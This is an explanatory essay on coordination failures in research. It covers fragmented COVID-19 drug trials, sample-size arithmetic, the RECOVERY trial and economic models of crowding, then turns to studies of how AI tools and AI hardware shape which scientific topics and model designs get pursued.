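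Many trials did not finish as planned. By mid-September 2020, 251 of the 580 trials that Mainoli and colleagues examined should have finished, but the registries listed only 33 of those as complete. Researchers often forget to update the registries, so the true number was probably higher. Nearly half of the 580 took place only in China, which by April had about 4 percent of the world's reported cases. One trial in Wuhan planned to test the antiviral drug remdesivir on 453 patients but had to stop at 236 because the local outbreak was ending. Its patients improved somewhat faster with the drug, but the difference could have been due to chance. A larger trial later found a similar benefit that was unlikely to be due to chance.

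Trials also measured different things. Mathioudakis, Fally and colleagues (2020), in *Outcomes Evaluated in Controlled Clinical Trials on the Management of COVID-19*, counted 3,948 separate outcomes in 415 trials. Deaths were recorded in about 64 percent of the trials, and every other outcome, including side effects, in fewer than half. Even among trials that rated patients' condition on the same type of scale, some defined success as a two-point improvement and others as a one-point improvement.

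Outcome measures are standards with a network effect: a trial's results are more useful if other trials have measured the same thing in the same way. Experts tried to set such a standard, but within a few months they had produced four different lists of core outcomes. According to Mainoli and colleagues, the lists would have helped most during the first wave in the northern hemisphere, but they came only after it.

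In January 2021 Janet Woodcock, who was about to lead the US drug regulator, the FDA, said that only 5 percent of more than 400 trials then underway were both randomized and large enough, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *More Collaborative Clinical Trials Sought to Combat COVID-19* (2021). A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance so that the groups being compared are otherwise alike. Woodcock also complained that most small trials had no comparison group. Surveys of early trials don't support this, and small size was the more common problem. Mainoli and colleagues found that 68 percent of the trials they surveyed were randomized and only 16 percent had a single group.

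### What a small trial can detect

Suppose that 25 percent of hospital patients die with ordinary care, and a drug cuts this to 20 percent. In a trial with 50 patients in each group, about 12 would die in one group and 10 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide. Researchers therefore try to make a trial large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, while limiting the risk of a false alarm from a useless drug to 5 percent. The chance of detecting a real effect is the trial's power. If the two death rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

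7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, an effect half as large needs roughly four times as many patients. For a fall from 25 to 20 percent, it gives 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 patients per group. That is as many as 22 median-sized trials would enroll between them.

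| Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Patients needed per group | Equivalent number of 100-patient trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,320 | 46 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 9 |
| 25% | 20% | 1,090 | 22 |

Other researchers did similar calculations at the time. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* gives 906 patients per group as the sample size needed to detect a fall from 20 to 15 percent.

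A trial of 100 patients has only about a 9 percent chance of detecting a drug that cuts deaths from 25 to 20 percent. If it does detect the drug, it will greatly exaggerate the benefit, because the gap between the groups has to reach about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the real difference is 5 points. Mainoli and colleagues found that even among trials designed mainly to measure deaths, half had 112 patients or fewer, so they could reliably detect a drug only if it prevented over 90 percent of deaths.

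There was no overall shortage of patients. The treatment trials that Janiaud and colleagues surveyed together planned to enroll 186,189 people, enough for 85 two-group trials of the size this example needs.

Some of the small trials were not meant to measure deaths. Of the 415 trials that Mathioudakis and colleagues studied, 178 were in phase 2, when researchers look for early signs that a treatment works and is safe. A hundred patients may be enough to show that a drug lowers the amount of virus in the body. But researchers then have to find out whether the drug keeps people alive, and few of the early trials could do that.

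### Britain's RECOVERY trial

The University of Oxford's RECOVERY trial tested several drugs at once in 176 National Health Service organizations. Doctors entered a patient's details on a website and noted which drugs were available and suitable. The system then randomly assigned the patient to one of those drugs or to usual care alone. Hospital staff filled in a single follow-up form when the patient went home, died or reached day 28, and other information came from routine health records. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days.

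Testing several drugs against one comparison group requires fewer patients than running separate trials. With 1,090 patients in each group, testing four drugs separately would require 8,720 people, while a shared trial would require 5,450. But an unusually healthy or sick comparison group would distort all four results in the same direction. The RECOVERY trial reduced this risk by assigning twice as many patients to usual care as to dexamethasone, a common steroid that reduces inflammation.

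In March 2020, the death rate was too uncertain to calculate how many patients the trial would need. Its steering committee later set a target, without seeing the results, of at least 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care. This gave the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20 to 16 percent, with a 1 percent risk of a false positive.

RECOVERY enrolled 11,303 patients between March 19 and June 8, an average of 138 a day, which is more than the median trial planned to enroll in total. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) compared 2,104 of these patients assigned dexamethasone with 4,321 who received usual care.

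| Breathing support at the start | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

This is about one fewer death for every eight patients treated while on ventilators. Patients who needed no help with breathing did slightly worse with the drug. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to treat them. Until then, many guidelines had advised against steroids for COVID-19, yet in some places as many as half of patients were getting them.

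By the formula above, a trial with two equal groups would need about 3,700 patients in each to detect the overall fall in mortality from 25.7 to 22.9 percent. A trial of ventilated patients alone would need only about 240 per group. Mainoli and colleagues had argued that early trials should concentrate on the patients most likely to die, and the dexamethasone result supports that argument. But in March nobody knew which patients would benefit, and RECOVERY was large enough for researchers to find out.

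The trial was just as useful for rejecting a drug. It assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that had attracted enormous interest, and 3,155 to usual care. medwireNews reports that 27.0 percent of the hydroxychloroquine group died, compared with 25.0 percent of those given usual care. Allowing for chance in the usual way, these figures rule out a reduction in deaths of more than about one percentage point. A trial of 100 patients with the same death rates couldn't have ruled out a reduction of 15 points.

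RECOVERY had weaknesses. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* points out that the trial had no placebo, so doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, and that it combined several levels of oxygen support into one category. Knowing the treatment is unlikely to affect whether anyone records a death, but it might have influenced the rest of a patient's care. Death rates in the comparison group were also high, so the benefit might be smaller in hospitals where fewer patients die.

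### Joining a shared trial

Suppose 22 hospitals have 100 patients each, and only a joint trial across all 22 hospitals can settle whether a drug works. A clear answer is worth 10 to each hospital. Running a small trial alone is worth 2, for the experience and the publication, while joining a shared trial that fails is worth nothing. Each hospital does better to join if all the others do, but to run its own trial if even one other stays out.

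This is a stag hunt with 22 hospitals as the hunters. It has two equilibria, one where every hospital joins and one where they all work alone, and the second is a coordination failure in the strict sense. A hospital should join if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that all the others will. If the other 21 decide independently, each must be about 93 percent likely to join for that chance to reach 20 percent.

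Having more hospitals than a joint trial needs makes it easier to reach the required size, but it also gives each hospital a reason to stay out. If 30 hospitals are available and 22 are enough, a hospital that stays out can still learn the answer from the joint trial and publish its own small study, for a total payoff of 12. If all 30 reason this way, there is no joint trial.

No one surveyed researchers about which of these situations they thought they were in. RECOVERY's design helped with both, because it required little work from each hospital and had the support of a national research network. Operation Warp Speed had coordinated vaccine development in the United States. Its former co-director, Moncef Slaoui, lamented that the same approach hadn't worked for treatments, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Woodcock added that the many small trials had caused shortages of staff and supplies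 and were competing for patients, so starting another one made it harder for existing trials to finish.

### Crowding onto the best problem

Many researchers also chose to test the same drugs. Of the 349 drug trials in Mainoli and colleagues' survey, 111 tested hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine. By June 2020 these drugs accounted for 132 of 562 randomized trials, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*.

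*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) explains how competition can draw too many researchers to the most valuable problems. In a small version of the model, two researchers choose between problems worth 10 and 6. Each has an independent 50% chance of success, and if both choose the same problem, they are equally likely to win the reward.

If both researchers choose the problem worth 10, they have a 75 percent chance of solving it, for an expected total of 7.5, or 3.75 each. If they split up, the one on the better problem expects 5 and the other expects 3, for a total of 8. Neither will choose the lesser problem, because 3 is less than 3.75. The second researcher on the better problem adds only 2.5 to the expected total but expects 3.75, and the extra 1.25 comes out of the first researcher's share.

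The result is crowding, as with the two laboratories in the opening example, and the researchers have no better equilibrium to reach. Talking wouldn't help here either, but a payment could. If the researcher left alone on the better problem paid the other researcher 1, each would expect a payoff of 4.

Some doubling up is worthwhile. If the second problem were worth less than 5, both researchers should work on the first. If it were worth more than 7.5, they would split up without encouragement. Crowding causes a loss only between those values, and the loss is at most 1.25.

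In the full model, with many researchers and problems, people keep joining the attractive problems until each person gains no more from those problems than from the least attractive one anyone is working on. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that allocating researchers better could produce up to about 20 percent more value, under one assumption about how the values of problems vary. Patents don't remove this loss, because they reward people for solving a problem but don't let anyone control who works on it. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidizing the less profitable lines of research instead.

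They identify a further loss when researchers can move on to another problem later. A valuable problem left unsolved this year can still be solved next year, so there is less reason for everyone to rush at it now. Individual researchers give this too little weight because someone else may solve the problem first. The argument is weaker in a pandemic, when a year's delay means many more deaths.

The model only partly fits the hydroxychloroquine trials. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that researchers know what each problem is worth, but nobody knew whether the drug worked. They also assume that each additional researcher adds less than the one before. In a drug trial, however, the first 50 patients reveal almost nothing about deaths, and a clear answer takes hundreds more. They acknowledge in a footnote that this kind of case could create a coordination failure in which nobody starts.

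So the chloroquine trials were both crowded and fragmented. Even with 100 patients each, the 111 trials would have enrolled 11,100 people, about five times the number needed in the earlier example. Putting 2,180 of them into one trial would have left enough people to test four other drugs in trials of the same size.

### Dead ends and parallel research

Competition also gives researchers a reason to keep quiet about failure. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that start on a risky project and can switch to a safer but less valuable one. A firm that finds the risky project is a dead end switches without telling its rival, because a rival still working on the risky project isn't competing for the safer reward.

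The rival may then waste months repeating the failure. It may also abandon a project that would have succeeded, because the longer it hears nothing, the more it suspects that the other firm has found a dead end and left. In the model, the firm that makes discoveries more slowly is the one that gives up too early.

Akcigit and Liu illustrate this by running their model with figures based on the drug industry. If the two firms don't share what they learn, together they spend 14.9 years of work on the risky line for each successful drug instead of 11, and the cost per drug rises from $382 million to $499 million. The model also shows a loss of about 12 percent even when the safe project offers a profit of only one dollar, because a firm then earns very slightly more by hiding a failure than by reporting it. Real firms probably wouldn't change their behavior so sharply over a dollar.

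As a remedy, Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms to report dead ends. Each firm would deposit money with a mediator, and whichever firm proved that a project was a dead end would receive a payment from the other. They present this as a theoretical possibility and don't claim that it is practical.

It is hard to tell how much of this happened with COVID-19. Trial registries show what others are testing, which the firms in the model can't see. But of the 66 trials in Mainoli and colleagues' survey that were complete by September 2020, only 19 had public results. Some of the other 47 had probably just finished, and academic researchers have less reason than drug companies to conceal a failure. Either way, other teams considering the same drugs couldn't learn from the missing results.

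Duplicated research can still be worth funding. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argue that when nobody knows which approach will work, society should usually fund several at once, even though two of them will sometimes make the same discovery. But they also conclude that competing researchers choose projects that are too similar.

Suppose two teams are trying to solve a problem worth 10 by the same method, which either works for both or fails for both, with equal probability. If it works, they split the reward, so each expects 2.5. One team could switch to an unrelated method with a 30 percent chance of success. That would raise the chance of a solution from 50 to 65 percent. But the team that switched would expect only 2.25, because it would succeed less often and would still split the reward when both methods worked. Its rival's expected reward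 would rise to 4.25. The team has no reason to count that gain, so it stays with the common method.

Dasgupta and Maskin assume that making the same discovery twice adds nothing, but they make an exception for independent confirmation. Confirmation is important in medicine because a second good trial in another country can show whether a result holds for different patients and hospitals. Two large trials of hydroxychloroquine would have been reasonable. More than a hundred trials, most of them unable to confirm anything, are much harder to justify.

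### Can pooling repair the loss?

Researchers can combine small trials in a meta-analysis, which gives larger trials more weight. If 22 randomized trials of the same drug all finished, recorded deaths and published their results, they would be nearly as informative as a single trial of 2,200 patients. They might be more convincing, because a mistake at one hospital would affect only a small part of the evidence.

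Few of the early drugs could have met those conditions. About 76 percent of the treatment trials that Janiaud and colleagues surveyed were randomized, and half listed death as an outcome. If these features were unrelated, it would take about 58 trials of a drug to get 22 that were randomized and listed death as an outcome. Hydroxychloroquine had 84 trials, but lopinavir–ritonavir, a widely tested antiviral combination, had only 45. Many of those trials would never finish. The concentration of trials on hydroxychloroquine therefore made it possible to pool its results, but left too few trials of most other drugs to do the same.

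Selective publication can also make the combined result wrong. If a drug cuts deaths from 25 to 20 percent, about two of the 22 small trials will find a statistically significant benefit, and both will overestimate it at least threefold. If those two are more likely to be published, a meta-analysis of only published trials will also overestimate the benefit. Mainoli and colleagues mention this danger and add that pooling is a slow and inefficient way to use patients.

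The smaller steroid trials could settle little. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* reports that six randomized trials other than RECOVERY found no difference in deaths. Steroids may still have had an effect in those trials. *Repurposed pharmacological agents for the potential treatment of COVID-19* describes one of them, CoDEX, a Brazilian trial of dexamethasone in 299 intensive-care patients. Treated patients spent more days alive and off a ventilator (6.6 compared with 4.0), but the difference in deaths wasn't statistically significant. If dexamethasone reduced deaths as much in CoDEX as it did among RECOVERY's ventilated patients, a trial of that size had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting the reduction.

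Pooled trial results showed that steroids reduced deaths, but this finding depended heavily on RECOVERY. RECOVERY supplied 6,425 of the 6,724 patients in *Dexamethasone for treating SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a meta-analysis of two trials. Researchers stopped other steroid trials once RECOVERY had published, so the smaller trials could add little more evidence.

Pooling would work better if researchers planned for it before enrolling anyone, by agreeing on the patients, the dose and the outcomes, and promising to share their results whatever they showed. Hospitals that couldn't join a common trial could still do this. But it requires much of the same coordination as a shared trial, and the four competing lists of core outcomes suggest that this is hard to arrange once an epidemic has begun.

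## AI tools in science: gains for researchers and a narrower range of topics

More than a hundred teams tested hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, partly because each separately thought the drugs looked promising. AI tools could cause similar crowding throughout science if they make some problems much easier to study than others. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this crowding in 41.3 million research papers. They found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that AI-assisted papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers.

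### Counting AI papers and measuring their range

The papers date from 1980 to early 2025 and cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers mostly develop AI methods instead of applying them. They trained a language model to recognize AI-assisted papers from their titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 percent of the total. Twelve experts labeled 1,320 papers, and the model scored 0.875 against their labels, where 1 is perfect.

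"AI" here covers much more than chatbots. The most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are decades old and which many scientists would call statistics. The language model can't detect uses of AI that the title and abstract don't mention, such as writing help from a chatbot.

In the study, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't.

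To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a second language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI-assisted papers at random from a field, found their average position, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper. They did the same for 1,000 papers that were not AI-assisted, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI-assisted papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

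Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work were 22 percent less likely to cite each other when that work was AI-assisted than when it was not. They describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on each other's work.

### Has AI narrowed science?

The 4.63 percent figure compares AI-assisted papers with other papers, rather than science before and after AI, so it doesn't establish Hao and colleagues' claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. AI-assisted papers can cover a smaller range of topics than other papers without science as a whole narrowing. Of 1,000 papers drawn at random from the whole dataset, only seven or eight would be AI-assisted, so the farthest paper would nearly always be one written without AI. Science as a whole would narrow only if scientists who took up AI abandoned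 unusual topics that nobody else then studied, which may be happening.

The proposed cause of the narrowing is that most AI methods learn from large numbers of examples, which gives scientists who want to use them a reason to move to topics with plenty of data. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was related to how much data a topic had, but hardly at all to its earlier popularity, impact or funding. This makes the explanation plausible, but the same pattern would appear if scientists stayed on their topics and only those who already had plenty of data took up AI.

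It is also unclear how much of the individual success is due to AI. Ambitious scientists in well-equipped laboratories may be both more productive and quicker to adopt new tools. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

Another problem is that the analysis of careers counts a scientist as an AI user after a single AI-assisted paper. Suppose that 0.75 percent of papers, chosen at random, use AI. Someone who writes 5 papers has a 4 percent chance of counting as an AI user, and someone who writes 50 has a 31 percent chance. In a population with equal numbers of each, AI users would average 45 papers and everyone else 24, even though AI had made nobody more productive. Scientists who leave research early also have less time to publish an AI-assisted paper, which makes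 the careers of AI users look more successful. If Hao and colleagues used the same definition when they compared output, it accounts for some of the threefold difference.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, though the results depend heavily on how scientists use it. This is compatible with a narrower range of topics, because a paper can combine ideas in a new way while addressing a popular topic. But this finding is also a correlation, so it doesn't establish that using AI caused the difference.

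### Proteins whose structure nobody knew

The release of AlphaFold2 in 2021 provides a better test. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps determine what the protein does in a cell. Reading the sequence of amino acids is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence. The company published 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and had published more than 200 million a year later.

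A prediction added little if researchers already knew the protein's structure from experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, therefore compared these "solved" proteins with the rest. They counted papers on 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported new structures. Before the release, research on the two groups changed at similar rates. Afterwards, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on solved ones, depending on how they counted papers that covered more than one protein. By 2024 the relative increase was 35 to 40 percent.

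The change was noticeable but didn't transform the field. About 8 percent of the proteins were solved, but each had been the subject of at least nine times as many papers as an unsolved one. On those figures, a 20 percent relative rise would increase unsolved proteins' share of the research from about 56 to 61 percent.

AlphaFold may not explain all of the 35 percent rise. By 2024 only about 2 percent of protein papers cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers, which is far too few to account for the rise unless most researchers who followed up the predictions didn't cite those papers. Hill and Stein suggest that many didn't, and show that papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 percent more often than papers on solved ones. They also compared very short proteins that received a prediction with even shorter ones that didn't. Research on the first group rose much more, but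 the estimate for 2024 ranges from a doubling to a 200-fold increase.

Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research, where scientists test whether small molecules bind to a protein, although these results were imprecise. They think researchers may first have to work out what a protein with a newly available structure does and whether it plays a part in disease. The structure is one of several complementary inputs that drug developers need, and AlphaFold made only that one easy to obtain.

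Researchers who determine structures by experiment also changed what they studied. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the share of experimental work on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold2's release. The fall then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued. The change was concentrated among proteins for which AlphaFold2 made confident predictions and in papers that cited it. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that laboratories reopening after the pandemic, or other AI models released around the same time, contributed to the change.

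### Which tools widen research?

Sun and colleagues argue that a tool's effect depends on where it improves the chance of success most. Suppose a scientist can choose a familiar problem worth 10 or a new one worth 20. The table shows the chance of solving each, followed by the expected payoff.

| | Familiar problem | New problem | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 60%, 6 | 20%, 4 | Familiar |
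| Tool A | 80%, 8 | 25%, 5 | Familiar |
| Tool B | 70%, 7 | 40%, 8 | New |

Tool A makes the new problem easier but widens the familiar problem's lead from 2 to 3. Tool B helps less with the familiar problem but doubles the chance of solving the new one, so the scientist switches to the new problem. A benchmark made up mostly of familiar problems would rank tool A higher.

AlphaFold2 seems more like tool B, because it can make good predictions for proteins that don't closely resemble any with a known structure. It also came with free predictions for nearly every known protein, so a biologist who had never used AI could look one up.

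AlphaFold's success still depended on plentiful data. Structural biologists had spent decades determining about 130,000 different structures by experiment, which at $100,000 each would have cost $13 billion. Since the 1990s they have had to deposit a structure in a public database to publish a paper about it. This rule meant that no laboratory had to build such a collection alone, which few would have had much reason to do. So AlphaFold fits Hao and colleagues' finding that AI use is concentrated where data are plentiful, but within structural biology it helped most with the proteins researchers knew least about. Funding data collection in neglected fields might therefore widen research more than discouraging AI in popular ones. The University of Chicago article also recommends encouraging research where data are scarce.

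The two studies also count different things. Hao and colleagues' method would probably miss a paper on fertilization by a biologist who looked up a predicted structure but didn't mention AI in the abstract. Hill and Stein's method would count that paper, but they studied only one tool, which was unusually successful.

More capable AI may have different effects from the older methods that make up most of Hao and colleagues' data. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. Limited AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it. They move to more novel questions only when AI can bridge large gaps. These results are theoretical and don't show where that threshold is or whether current systems have passed it.

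### Research that pays off later

Scientists can also neglect a field because its results won't be useful for years. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) shows why markets may provide too little of this research even when everyone knows it will be valuable. Its motivating example is transport, where companies long concentrated on improving gasoline vehicles even though they expected a large market for alternatives eventually.

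In the simplest version of his model, a researcher divides time between a current technology and a future one. Improving the current technology earns money immediately, but improving the future one earns nothing until it comes into use. By then somebody else may have produced a better version, and the researcher would receive nothing from it, even if it built on the researcher's work.

Suppose an improvement is worth 10 in each period of use, and there is a 50 percent chance that the future technology replaces the current one in the second period. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that, before the second period, someone else makes a follow-up improvement, which raises the value from 10 to 12 and ends the first researcher's earnings. A success on the current technology then earns the researcher 10 at once and an average of 2.5 later, while a success on the future technology earns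 only the 2.5. Society still benefits from the follow-up improvement, so the two successes are worth 15.5 and 5.5 to society. The last two columns assume that the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent.

| Chance of being overtaken | Researcher's reward (current, future) | Value to society (current, future) | Time researcher spends on future technology | Best share for society |
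|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5, 2.5 | 15.5, 5.5 | 4% | 11% |
| 90% | 10.5, 0.5 | 15.9, 5.9 | 0.2% | 12% |

When follow-up improvements become more likely, early work on the future technology becomes slightly more valuable to society but almost worthless to the person doing it. In Acemoglu's full model, which has many researchers, all of them may work on current technologies even when moving some of them off those technologies would make the economy grow faster. This is a coordination failure only in a loose sense, because under the conditions he gives for a single equilibrium, the researchers could not reach a better one by talking to each other.

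In the model, patents that collected royalties from every later improvement would solve the problem, but they would require laser makers, for example, to pay Einstein's heirs. A more practical remedy is to have researchers with different abilities, interests and beliefs, because some of them will work on the future technology even if it pays less. Acemoglu sees this as a possible justification for universities and independent laboratories. He also acknowledges that nobody knows whether too little research was done on alternatives to fossil fuels.

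The argument applies less directly to academic science, where scientists get credit when later papers cite their work. But a scientist who needs a job in three years can't wait ten years for citations. If AI tools make data-rich topics the fastest way to publish, those topics may also attract some of the researchers whose unusual interests would otherwise have kept research varied.

### The hardware lottery

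AI researchers face similar pressures when they choose what kind of model to study. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks didn't bring large improvements in image recognition until 2011 and 2012. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which ordinary processors did slowly. Graphics processors, designed for video games and animation, could do many of these simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

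This is strong evidence that unsuitable hardware can delay a good idea, because the idea worked once researchers tried it on suitable hardware. Larger training datasets probably helped too, so hardware may not explain the whole delay.

Hooker worries that more specialized chips will make unusual ideas even harder to test. Capsule networks, a design for recognizing images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialized for multiplying matrices. Developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years, and makes commercial sense only if people will use the chip for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore prefer to serve models that are already popular, and researchers prefer models that run well on existing chips. Chips and models are complements with an indirect network effect between them, as typewriters and trained typists were.

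### Did transformers win because of the chips?

Most large language models use the transformer, a design introduced in 2017. It runs very well on graphics processors because most of its computation is multiplying large matrices. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how this advantage can reinforce itself, as a model that trains efficiently attracts more investment and better software, which make it still more attractive. Chip design is now increasing the commitment to transformers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that start-ups including Etched and d-Matrix are designing chips specifically for them.

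Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, warns that chips specialized for transformers could push aside approaches that might be better in the long run. One example he gives is text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining all of it over several steps. The example is awkward because a text diffusion model can itself be built from a transformer. Yazdanbakhsh also notes that focusing on methods that suit current hardware can speed up progress, as it did for neural networks.

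*Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) provides some evidence against the idea that chips determine which AI models succeed. It finds that chipmakers adapted their products to new kinds of image model only after those models had become established. Nvidia, for example, didn't design its A100 processor for diffusion models, which now generate many AI images. Several quite different designs succeeded one another on graphics processors, so the hardware left room for competition. But this history doesn't contradict Hooker, since all of those designs may have become established partly because they ran well on the chips researchers already had.

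*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes SEAD, a rival to the transformer, and attributes the transformer's success to its fit with graphics processors. According to the paper, SEAD is a standard convolutional network during training and benefits fully from the same processors. If other researchers don't adopt SEAD, slow training on current chips is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

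None of these sources shows that another design would have beaten the transformer on different hardware. Hooker says it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded with other chips, and *The Giant Hippocampus* also notes that the hardware lottery doesn't prove the alternatives superior. An untested design may be better, but it may also have weaknesses that no chip could fix. There was similar uncertainty about reactor designs that nobody had built at full size.

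Somebody would have to pay to find out whether a rival to the transformer would do better on a chip designed for it. Suppose training a transformer costs $10 million, and the rival needs half as many calculations but does them at a fifth of the speed on current chips. Training the rival would cost $25 million, so no laboratory would choose it. On a suitable chip, training it would cost $5 million, and if the chip cost $50 million to develop, it would pay for itself after ten training runs. A laboratory that planned only two runs wouldn't develop the chip, even if it was sure of the saving. It could still check whether the rival needs fewer calculations by training small versions of both designs on its existing hardware and counting calculations instead of hours. Small models don't always predict how large ones will perform, but if the rival needed more calculations even at that size, the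 case for developing a chip for it would be weak.
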